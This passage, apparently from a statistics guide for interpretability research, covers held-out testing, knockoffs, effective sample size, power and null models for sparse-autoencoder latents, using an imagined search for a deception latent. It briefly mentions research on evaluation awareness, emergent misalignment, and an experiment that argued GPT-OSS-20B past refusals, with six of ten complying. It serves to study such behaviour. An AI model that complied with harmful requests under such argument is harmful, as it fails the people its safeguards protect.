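Measuring d again on held-out prompts removes this bias. Instead of writing new prompts, the team could split the existing ones, using ten per condition to choose a latent and the other ten to test it. The minimum of 12 wouldn't apply to either half, because the first is used only to rank latents and the second to test just one, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Both the ranking and the estimate of d would be noisier than with all twenty prompts per condition.

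*Readable, Faithful, Used* reports held-out values as its main results. In the first check, locations were chosen on half of the data and scored on the other half, over 200 random splits. In the second, they were chosen on three prompt templates and scored on a fourth. The second check is more demanding because a location that depends on the wording of the templates can pass the first but will probably fail the second.

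The held-out data should also not be used to name the latent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training an SAE, 20% for scoring its latents and 20% for a final test. An improved version of the experiment used one part of the data to choose the concept for each latent and another to evaluate that choice. Guo and colleagues similarly selected latents with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others.

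*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) corrects for multiple testing only among the latents it has already selected. Its SAEs work on text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts, rather than on a language model's internal activations. For each of three datasets, a regression picks 20 latents that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. A language model describes each latent in words, and another marks which held-out texts fit the description. The paper then tests whether the 20 descriptions predict the outcome, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. In total, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with at most 24 for the other methods tested.

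Dividing by 20 is correct here even though the SAEs had many more latents, because the held-out texts played no part in choosing the 20. The test covers the description as well as the latent, so a latent with the wrong name would often fail. But the held-out sets contained 4,400 to 12,000 items, enough that even weak effects can pass. One significant description, about photography and images, had an AUC of 0.51 for predicting clicks, where 0.5 is chance.

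### The knockoffs study

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a different method, called Model-X knockoffs. For each latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy, or knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the originals and copies together. For each latent, the researcher computes

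W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, its knockoff is equally likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore indicates how many uninformative latents have W above t. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest t for which

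(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every latent with W ≥ t. This limits the false discovery rate to q without computing any p-values.

The study applied this to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. It kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of the 32,768 in a layer 3 SAE. The classifier was a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. With a 10% target, the threshold t was 0.158 and the rule selected 129 latents, about 25% of the 512.

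The formula implies that at most 11 latents had W ≤ −0.158, compared with the 129 selected. If the knockoffs were adequate, this imbalance is good evidence that many of the latents carry information about sentiment. The paper's other evidence is weaker. W was much higher for the selected latents than for the rejected ones (Cohen's d = 1.79), but the latents were selected for having high W. Comparing the top quarter of normally distributed noise with the rest would give a d of about 2.5. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same data used to fit it.

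The paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents "represent noise or spurious correlations" doesn't follow. A latent can also miss the threshold because its effect is too small to detect with 4,096 sentences, or because it is redundant, since W measures only what a latent adds to the other 511. If two latents both track praise, the penalty may give nearly all the weight to one, and the other won't be selected even though it is a good indicator of sentiment. The paper also describes the latents with the most negative W as misleading patterns, but uninformative latents should have negative values about half the time, and the selection rule depends on this.

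The 10% target limits the average share of false positives over repeated studies, and the share in any one study can be higher. It therefore doesn't justify reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", as the paper suggests researchers could. The knockoffs are also generated randomly, and the study used only one random seed, so another run could select a somewhat different set of features.

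Even the average guarantee depends on how closely the knockoffs imitate real latents. The method makes no assumption about how the labels depend on the latents, but it requires the latents' joint distribution, which the study approximated as Gaussian. The third-ranked latent fired on only 5.2% of sentences, whereas a Gaussian copy has a nonzero value on practically every sentence. Because of this mismatch, a regression may treat the latent and its copy differently whatever the labels are, and W would then no longer be symmetric for uninformative latents. Running the whole procedure many times with shuffled labels would test the approximation. If the procedure selected anything in much more than a tenth of the runs, the approximation would have failed.

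The method also needs more samples than latents to estimate the correlations reliably, so the study tested only 1.6% of the dictionary. Choosing the most active latents ignores the labels, so it doesn't bias the result, but it may exclude rare and specific latents. With 40 prompts, the deception team could test fewer than 40 latents this way. The team could estimate the correlations from thousands of unlabelled prompts, but would still have only 40 labelled examples for the classifier.

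The numerator in the knockoff+ rule is at least 1, so with a 10% target the rule selects either no latents or at least ten, and can never select just one deception latent, however strong the evidence.

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Gaussian knockoffs selected none of them. The selection rule may help to explain this result. If Khera used the knockoff+ rule with the same 5% target as for the main method, it could only have selected none or at least 20 latents.

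Khera's method selected six latents, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. It uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values limits the false discovery rate under any dependence between latents, and researchers can stop collecting data at any time. To select six of 89 latents at a 5% target, each needs an e-value of at least 297. Khera compared the model's output with and without each latent. The knockoffs study tested only whether latents were associated with a label, which, as that paper acknowledges, doesn't show that the model uses them.

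## How many independent samples a study has and needs

Tests for selecting latents take the number of samples as given, and most assume that the samples are independent. In the imaginary deception study, with one activation from each of 40 prompts, that assumption is reasonable if the team wrote every prompt from scratch, but not if it built the prompts from a template or counted several activations per prompt as separate samples.

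### What a token is worth

Suppose a model answers 20 deceptive prompts with 200 tokens each, and researchers count all 4,000 tokens as independent samples. This is pseudoreplication, because a latent that is active on one token of a response is often active on the others too.

The damage depends on ρ, the correlation between two tokens of the same response. If a latent's value has variance σ² across tokens, its average over a response of m tokens has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. Averaging over n independent responses divides this by n. An average of N independent samples would have variance σ²/N, and setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

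N = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20 responses of 200 tokens and ρ = 0.5, N is about 40. Longer responses would barely increase N, because it can't exceed n/ρ, which is 40 here.

A test that uses 4,000 as its sample size will often find differences that don't exist. If both conditions have 20 such responses and nothing differs between them, the results are as follows:

| Correlation within a response | Effective samples per condition | False positives at p < 0.05 |
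| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1,338 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 191 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 84% |

The correlation also varies between latents. A latent that fires on commas may have a ρ near zero, while one that responds to a formal tone stays active for a whole response and so has a high ρ. Ranking latents by token-level p-values therefore favours those that follow the topic or style of a few responses.

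The simplest remedy is to average each latent over each response and compare the 20 averages from one group with the 20 from the other. In a permutation test, the team should shuffle labels between whole responses, because it assigned the labels to responses, not tokens. Other designs need a different shuffle. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares two types of attention head, the components that move information between tokens. Both types can occur in the same layer, and heads in the same layer share their inputs. The paper therefore shuffles labels only within layers, so that a difference between layers isn't mistaken for a difference between types.

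Many answers to the same question also amount to fewer independent samples. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, collected 2,100 answers to 83 questions from three fine-tuned copies of a model and found that 27.7% were misaligned. Nadaf treated the question as the unit of analysis, which gave a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If all 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 1.9 points either side of the estimate. The actual interval is about as wide as 170 independent answers would give.

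### Other links between samples

Related tokens can also make a probe look far more accurate than it is. In one demonstration, a researcher recorded activations at every token, over 10,000 in total, while a small reasoning model answered 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The researcher split the activations at random into training and test sets and trained a linear classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a token came from. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

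A deception probe tested this way could score well by matching each test token to training tokens from the same response and outputting their label, without having learned anything about deception. To prevent this, the team should keep all tokens of a response on the same side of the split. The test is then fair, but the probe can still fit the peculiarities of individual responses during training. Using only one activation per response may therefore even give a better probe.

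Random subsamples of one dataset are not independent either. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, studied how the shape of a cloud of activations changes during fine-tuning. From each cloud of 250 prompts, they drew 64 subsamples of 160. Treating the subsamples as independent pushed p-values far below 0.05, so they averaged the 64 results into one and based their main conclusions on effect sizes.

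Two subsamples share about 102 prompts on average, so simple averages computed from them would have a correlation of 0.64. By the formula, the 64 subsamples are then equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, so together they provide about as much information as the original 250 prompts.

Malhotra and colleagues asked whether three training objectives change activations differently, but initially had only one training run per objective for each model. A claim about objectives needs several runs of each, however many prompts each run processes. With only one run per objective, every reassignment of the labels gave the same test statistic, so a permutation test was impossible. They then repeated the early part of training for three of the models, with three runs per objective, and found no significant difference between objectives at that stage (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998). They give the smallest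 possible p-value for nine runs as about 0.0006. But their statistic doesn't depend on which group has which name, so six of the 1,680 possible assignments always give the same value, and the real minimum is about 0.004.

Dependence between samples can also change the chance rate. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model choosing between two paths represents the path it rejects. The tasks came in pairs with opposite correct answers. The original plan counted a pair as a success if a probe got both answers right, and assumed a chance rate of 25%. But a probe with no information about the correct answers gets both right half the time if it always gives opposite answers within a pair. In simulations with such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced it with a test of accuracy on single tasks, averaged over each family of related tasks. This reduced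 the false positive rate to between 2.2% and 2.5%, in line with the intended 2.5%.

### Prompts from one template or one model

The 20 deceptive prompts may be related to one another. If the team wrote four templates and filled each in five ways, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 7.

Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting ordinary use, keeping the task texts the same. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different wordings. Across four models, measured awareness of being tested correlated positively with model size for 21 of the 36 wording combinations and negatively for the other 15.

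Only 27% of the variance in these directions was common to all wordings. A direction from one wording therefore has a cosine of about √0.27 = 0.52 with the common part. A researcher who wants the common part cannot raise this cosine by adding tasks, but averaging over ten independently written pairs of wordings would raise it to about 0.89. Noël estimates that a study needs about nine wordings to rank models reliably, assuming that models differ as much as published results suggest.

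Prompts written by one language model can have a similar problem. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam-detection probes using 1 to 10 real spam emails and additional ones written by a model. Doubling the number of examples with generated emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Performance fell when generated emails increased the number to ten or twenty times the original, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

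The effective sample size can't explain the fall, because it levels off as related samples are added but never decreases. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to learn the writing style of the model that wrote the emails. A team that expands 20 deceptive prompts into 400 should therefore have several models or people write them, and test on prompts from a writer whose work isn't in the training set.

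### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Once the team knows how many independent samples it has, it can work out which effects it is likely to find. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a study detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. For a comparison of two conditions, the number of independent prompts needed in each is about

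n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the true Cohen's d. The value of z₁ comes from the significance threshold and is 1.96 for p < 0.05. The value of z₂ comes from the power and is 0.84 for 80%.

If the team chooses one latent in advance, it needs about 25 prompts per condition to detect an effect of d = 0.8. If it tests all 32,768 latents with a Bonferroni correction, z₁ rises to 4.81 and it needs about 100, only four times as many. Even for the 3.1 million tests across all layers and pooling methods, it would need about 130.

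The next table gives the MDE at 80% power for different sample sizes, with a small correction because the formula slightly underestimates the MDE for small samples.

| Independent prompts per condition | MDE, one latent chosen in advance | MDE, Bonferroni over 32,768 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

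With 20 prompts per condition, a latent with a true effect size of d = 0.8 has about a 1 in 200 chance of passing the Bonferroni correction. If the dictionary contained 50 such latents, the team would most likely find none.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns against treating the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as a significance threshold. A latent whose true d equals the deception study's Bonferroni threshold of 1.8 would pass about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured value as to raise it. A latent needs a true d of about 2.1, the MDE at 80% power, to pass in 80% of studies.

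The same paper gives a formula for yes/no outcomes measured twice on the same items, such as whether a model lies before and after an intervention. Items with the same outcome both times don't show which condition is better. If p is the share of items whose outcome changes, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is (z₁ + z₂)√(p/n). With 200 prompts, 10% of which change, the MDE is about 6 percentage points. With 40 prompts it would be 14 points, but the difference can't exceed 10 points when only 10% change. An exact test needs at least six changes to reach significance at the 0.05 level, and if there are only six, all must be in the same direction.

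Repeated measurements can still help, though their correlation limits how much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question reduced the minimum detectable effect (MDE) from 13.2% to 7.5%. Because the MDE is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, tripling the number of questions would have reduced it by about as much.

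The book also recommends estimating the variance from a pilot study and adding a margin. But if the team picked the best latent from thousands, it should not take the expected effect size from the pilot, because that selection inflates the estimate. If the team planned its next study around the deception latent's d of 1.4, it would calculate that it needs only about ten prompts per condition. With that many prompts, the study would have about 40% power if the true d were 0.8.

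The team should not keep adding prompts and retesting until the result becomes significant. Testing at p < 0.05 after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The team can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using a method designed for repeated testing, such as the e-values in Khera's study.

### Power in a study of refusal

Reblitz-Richardson reports several cases in which statistical power changed the conclusions of a research programme. One experiment on the open model OLMo-3 copied activations from one request in a matched pair into the model's run on the other, and measured how its tendency to refuse changed. Some runs copied the whole activation, and others copied only the part in a three-dimensional subspace associated with moral content.

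With 11 pairs, the conclusion was that refusal relies on features outside the moral subspace, because one effect exceeded its minimum detectable effect and another did not. With 23 pairs and a direct comparison of effect sizes, the conclusion was more modest. Copying the moral part changed refusal by 0.028, compared with 0.083 for copying everything.

Comparing each effect with its own minimum detectable effect (MDE) is unreliable because the MDE depends on the sample size. The MDE for refusal was 0.024 with 23 pairs, so it would have been about 0.034 with 11. An effect of 0.028 would be above the MDE in the larger study and below it in the smaller one, even if the model behaved identically in both. Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing effects by their ratio, with a confidence interval for the difference between ratios.

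The programme later added 19 pairs, which were inconclusive on their own. Pooling all 42 pairs made the main interval a third narrower. A secondary comparison of ratios remained unresolved, as predicted in the power table prepared in advance, with an estimate of 0.21 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. If the estimate stayed at 0.21 and the interval kept shrinking with the square root of the sample size, the interval would exclude zero at about 75 pairs in total.

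In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating the experiment with a larger sample, but calculations on saved results showed that no feasible sample would be enough. Even if the square-root rule applied, narrowing the interval to the width achieved in OLMo would take about 245 times as much data. The model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so an intervention meant to increase refusal could barely raise the rate. The programme dropped the repeat and tested interventions that reduce refusal instead.

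A very small sample can also make a result look certain when it isn't. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning in favour of compliance before GPT-OSS-20B answered seven requests that it normally refused, and it still refused all seven. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave an interval of zero width because every resample of seven refusals contains only refusals. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives a 95% upper bound of about 43% for the true rate of compliance. The rule is rough for so few trials, and the exact one-sided bound is 35%. In a later test with graded arguments, the model complied with six of ten such requests when given the strongest arguments.

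By the same calculation, if the deception latent never fires on the 20 honest prompts, it could still fire on up to 14% of honest prompts in general. A lie detector based on it could then raise a false alarm about one in seven times the model is honest.

### Null results from too little data

Small samples can also hide real features. In Sion's study, the first attempt to decode the rejected path had an accuracy of 0.479, close to the chance rate of 0.5. Sion classed this result as inconclusive, rather than as evidence that the model does not represent the path, because the same kind of probe failed a sensitivity check. The probe had to identify the first state on the path the model chose from 12 candidates, and its accuracy was 0.399, below the 0.80 that Sion had required in advance.

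The choice of layer and the amount of data had both limited the probe. Its accuracy on the check rose from 0.394 with about 218 training tasks to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. With still more data, it reached 0.886 on new tasks. A study that stopped at 218 tasks could have concluded that the model barely represents the state, even though the model had just chosen that state and its prompt named it.

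Even the improved probe did not detect the rejected path when the experiment ruled out shortcuts through the representations of the candidate answers. Its accuracy was 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557), so a strong signal for this type of probe is unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. Sion considered a final test with 600 task families but estimated its power at only 0.35 if the true advantage were 0.02. A power of 0.80 would require about 1,900 families. Sion did not run the test, which avoided another null result that readers could have mistaken for evidence that no signal exists.

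Plotting a learning curve takes little work and can show whether a study has too few samples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests SAEs by training classifiers on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled documents per class, with five random selections at each size. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, a poor result may only mean that there was too little data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs reduce the need for data, since a few latents that match human concepts might be easier to learn from than 4,096 raw numbers. They used 113 classification tasks with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. For each task, they chose the best of several ordinary probes using validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any sample size, even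 though the procedure chose them for up to 40 of the tasks.

The weakness does not seem limited to small samples. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic activations whose true features are known. With ample data, linear probes reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. These studies give the deception team little reason to think that searching an SAE dictionary will make up for having only 40 prompts. They don't show that individual latents are spurious, because they measure prediction.

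### Large effects and small samples

Small samples can be reasonable when effects are very large. Testing a latent chosen in advance with a true d of 2 takes only about six independent prompts per condition for 80% power. Collecting hundreds of prompts to confirm such an effect would add little.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that probes can learn from very few positive examples if there are many negative ones. When they trained probes on 1 to 10 spam emails, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equal number raised the AUC (the chance that the probe scores a random spam email above a random ordinary one) by 0.045 on average for the best probes. In a test of honesty detection with 340 negative examples, the gain was 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared in both tests.

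However, they could measure these gains only because they had separate, balanced test sets. A team with three known cases of deception might train a useful probe on them, but could not tell how well it worked. If the team found three more cases and the probe caught all of them, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%.

A large measured effect can also come from prompts that are too similar. Using one template per condition reduces the spread within each condition, which increases Cohen's d. Suppose prompts from the same template have a correlation of ρ on some latent. The variance within a template is then (1 − ρ)σ², while the difference between two arbitrary templates has a variance of 2ρσ². With many prompts per template, the typical size of d is about

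√(2ρ / (1 − ρ))

even if neither template has anything to do with deception. For ρ = 0.5, this is 1.4, the same as the deception latent's effect size. Increasing the sample from 20 to 2,000 prompts per template would leave d at about 1.4 and make the p-value far smaller. With 20 prompts per condition, each from a different template, chance differences would typically be only about 0.3. A d of 1.4 for a latent chosen in advance would then be good evidence of a real difference between the conditions.

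## Null models and positive controls

The false-positive rates worked out so far depend on assumptions about activations, such as that they are normally distributed, which may not hold. Researchers can instead measure how often a method produces false findings by running it on a null model, a version of the data or network from which they have removed the supposed effect. They can also run it on a positive control, where they know the effect is present, to check that the method finds it.

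### The salmon and the random network

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes a well-known null model from brain imaging. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels (small volumes), at a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, and the count varies a lot because signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. When the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no voxels passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

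Every major imaging package already included corrections for multiple comparisons. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of the 2008 brain-imaging papers in each of five journals had used one. They also warned that a correction doesn't fix the inflated correlations of voxels selected for being highly correlated. Top-ranked latents have the same problem.

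The salmon's counterpart in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the BERT model with random weights. Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably remove that model's chance correlations with sentiment, as it removed the fish's active voxels. But the paper also reports a simple probe trained to predict the sentiment of the same 300 film-review sentences from each layer's activations. The probe beat chance in cross-validation, which tests it on sentences held out from training, and the correction would not necessarily remove that result.

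### What success on a random network implies

The case against a method that finds features in random networks has five steps:

1. A network with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment, so it contains no learned mechanism for detecting it.
2. The method reports a sentiment feature in that network anyway.
3. The method would therefore probably report one in a trained network too, whether or not training had produced a mechanism.
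4. A result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
5. So a sentiment feature that the method reports in a trained network is weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

Suppose a method reports a feature in 95% of networks that have the mechanism and in 90% of those that don't. If the probability that a network has the mechanism starts at 50%, a positive report would raise it to only 51%. If the method reported a feature in just 5% of networks without the mechanism, a positive report would raise the probability to 95%.

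Step 3 is the most debatable. Random networks differ from trained ones in many ways besides lacking the mechanism, so a method's error rate on random networks may differ from its error rate on trained ones. The conclusion also applies only to the bare claim that a feature exists. If a probe has 90% accuracy on the trained network and 65% on random ones, the gap is still evidence that training contributed something.

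A stronger objection is that the probe is detecting real information about the input. Random layers scramble their input, but different sentences usually still produce different activations. A probe can learn which activations go with words like "wonderful" and "dull" and correctly predict the sentiment of new sentences. The salmon's voxels, by contrast, contained no information about the photographs.

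This objection holds if the claim is only that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not if the claim is that the model learned to represent sentiment, because the probe also works on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons* accepts this distinction and treats how much better the probe does on the trained network than on random ones as the result that matters. In the deception study, if a model with random weights also separated new deceptive prompts from new honest ones, the wording of the prompts would be enough to explain the separation.

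### Which null model answers which question

*The Dead Salmons* lists several null models and asks researchers to report which one they used, because each answers a different question.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | Could chance, including the search for the strongest result, explain the finding? |
| Random rotation of one layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on particular neurons or latents? |
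| Reinitialised blocks | The embeddings and any layers left alone | Did training these blocks add anything to what they receive? |
| Wholly random network | The architecture and the division of text into tokens | Did training add anything at all? |

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. The probe on random BERT could pass a shuffled-label test, because its accuracy reflects a real link between words and sentiment. Only a comparison with other random networks would show that this link does not come from training. A random rotation can test a claim about a single neuron, or about a latent if the SAE stays fixed, but it can't test a difference of means, because it leaves the separation between the two conditions unchanged.

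*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of human brain activity, describes its random-weight models as a matched reference and not a permutation null. Comparing the trained models with them tests whether training improves predictions beyond what the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout already provide.

Another common null replaces the direction under study with random ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 100 benchmark prompts and 100 real user conversations to test directions meant to separate evaluations from ordinary use. Random directions had an AUC near 0.5 at every layer of six models, compared with 0.7 or more for the directions under study. This shows that an arbitrary direction wouldn't separate the two sets, but a direction that tracks the format of the prompts would also beat random ones.

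A feature's name needs a null model too. The imaginary team named its latent after reading the texts that activated it most strongly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators the sentences that scored highest on individual coordinates of BERT's activations. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets and in 82% of the sets for random directions. They found one in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie far along any direction tend to have something in common, so a clear theme among a latent's top texts doesn't show that the latent is special.

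### Why 20 null draws can be enough

To get a p-value, a researcher applies the whole method to B null models and counts how many give a result at least as large as the real one:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the B null models, its result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 results. The chance that it ranks first is therefore 1/(B + 1) for any B. With 20 null models this is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a real result that ranks above all 20 is significant at the 0.05 level.

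More draws still help, because a single unlucky draw matters less. With B = 20, one null result above the real one raises the p-value to 0.095. With B = 100, four null results can exceed the real one and the p-value is still just under 0.05. A team that tested all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B separately with a Bonferroni correction would need at least 639 draws. Twenty could be enough if the team instead compared the real model's highest score over all layers with each null model's highest score.

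*The Dead Salmons* points out that many null models take little compute, since they need no retraining and some take a single forward pass or less. In the deception study, running 40 prompts through 20 randomised networks would take 800 short forward passes, which would be enough to test a difference of means or a probe. Testing the search for latents would take far more compute, because an SAE trained on the real model's activations would not fit those of a random network, and the team would have to train a new SAE for each random network.

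### Three findings tested against random networks

*The Dead Salmons* applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks each time. For sentiment, it trained linear probes on the average activation of each of 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. Training may still have helped. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, and a test on more sentences might confirm it.

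For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the probes used the activations of individual tokens in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and remains after they pass through random layers.

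The third test concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes were trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. This measures how consistently the trained model beats the random ones, and the gain itself can still be small. Most of the map was already in the embeddings, but a comparison with random guessing would have credited it to the later layers.

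### Random transformers and partly random SAEs

Researchers often judge SAE latents by an automated interpretability score. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and then uses the description to predict which tokens activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. They made one kind of copy by replacing all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another by replacing all the weights except the embeddings, and a third by using the weights from before training.

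In the largest model, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time, and the score fell to near chance. A high score therefore requires latents that follow some pattern in the text, but that pattern doesn't have to come from training.

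Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that fires only on the word "bank" is easy to describe accurately in either kind of network, so a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found learned concepts. The result doesn't show that latents in trained models are artefacts or that their descriptions are wrong.

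Some methods succeed less often on random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's raw dimensions and counts a concept as found if its AUC reaches 0.75. None of 175 concepts passed in randomised copies of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and 11 passed in a randomised copy of Mistral 7B. The paper used only one random seed, but the method's results on trained networks are more informative because it finds so few concepts in random ones.

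Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained transformer unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder contains the latents' directions. In two versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of 73,728 latents.

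The third version came closest to a normal SAE. Its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and in another type of SAE it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% with full training. But it was only partly random, because training could still change its directions considerably and the encoder was trained without constraints. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target.

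The frozen versions did worse on most measures. The SAE with a frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, such as the country a city is in, compared with about 0.73 for the fully trained SAE. But it matched the fully trained SAE at recognising a concept from the single best latent, with an accuracy of 0.70 in one comparison.

We can learn little about random latents from that last comparison, because the test uses how active each latent is, which the trained encoder determines. The frozen encoder is a better null model for this test. Its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so latents with random activation patterns achieved three quarters of the trained SAE's gain over chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. If so, the imaginary team could have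 found a respectable "deception latent" in a dictionary whose encoder was never trained. Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticizing how the field evaluates SAEs, not rejecting SAEs.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a random dictionary as a control for an SAE. The SAE detected a change that fine-tuning makes in a model's activations, beyond the differences between training runs. The random dictionary detected the change about as clearly, so the paper doesn't present the detection as evidence about SAE features. It tested only one random dictionary, and others might do better or worse.

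### When the null model saturates

A null model can also be too hard to beat. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction associated with refusing a request lies within a "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions from moral contrasts. The score is the share of the direction's length that lies within this space. A direction drawn uniformly at random in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically score about 0.03. That is too easy to beat, because even unrelated directions overlap when activations vary mostly along a few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used a covariance-matched null, which draws random directions that vary in the same way as the activations. A score counted only if it exceeded the scores of 95% of these directions.

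In Qwen2.5 7B, this threshold was 0.92 out of a possible 1. A single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in the activations, so most of the random directions pointed largely along it. If the rest of the variance is spread over many dimensions, 5% of such directions have a cosine above 0.92 with that coordinate. Any subspace that contains the coordinate will then produce a threshold of about 0.92, even if the subspace has nothing to do with morality. The equivalent threshold for the cosine between two directions was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama 3.1 8B, where one coordinate accounted for 32% of the variance.

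A saturated null makes almost any direction look ordinary. Researchers who ignore this may report that two features are unrelated when the test had little chance of detecting a relation. An easier null doesn't solve the problem, because a dominant coordinate can raise the cosine between two directions. In Qwen, directions from two different moral datasets had a cosine of 0.90 partly for this reason.

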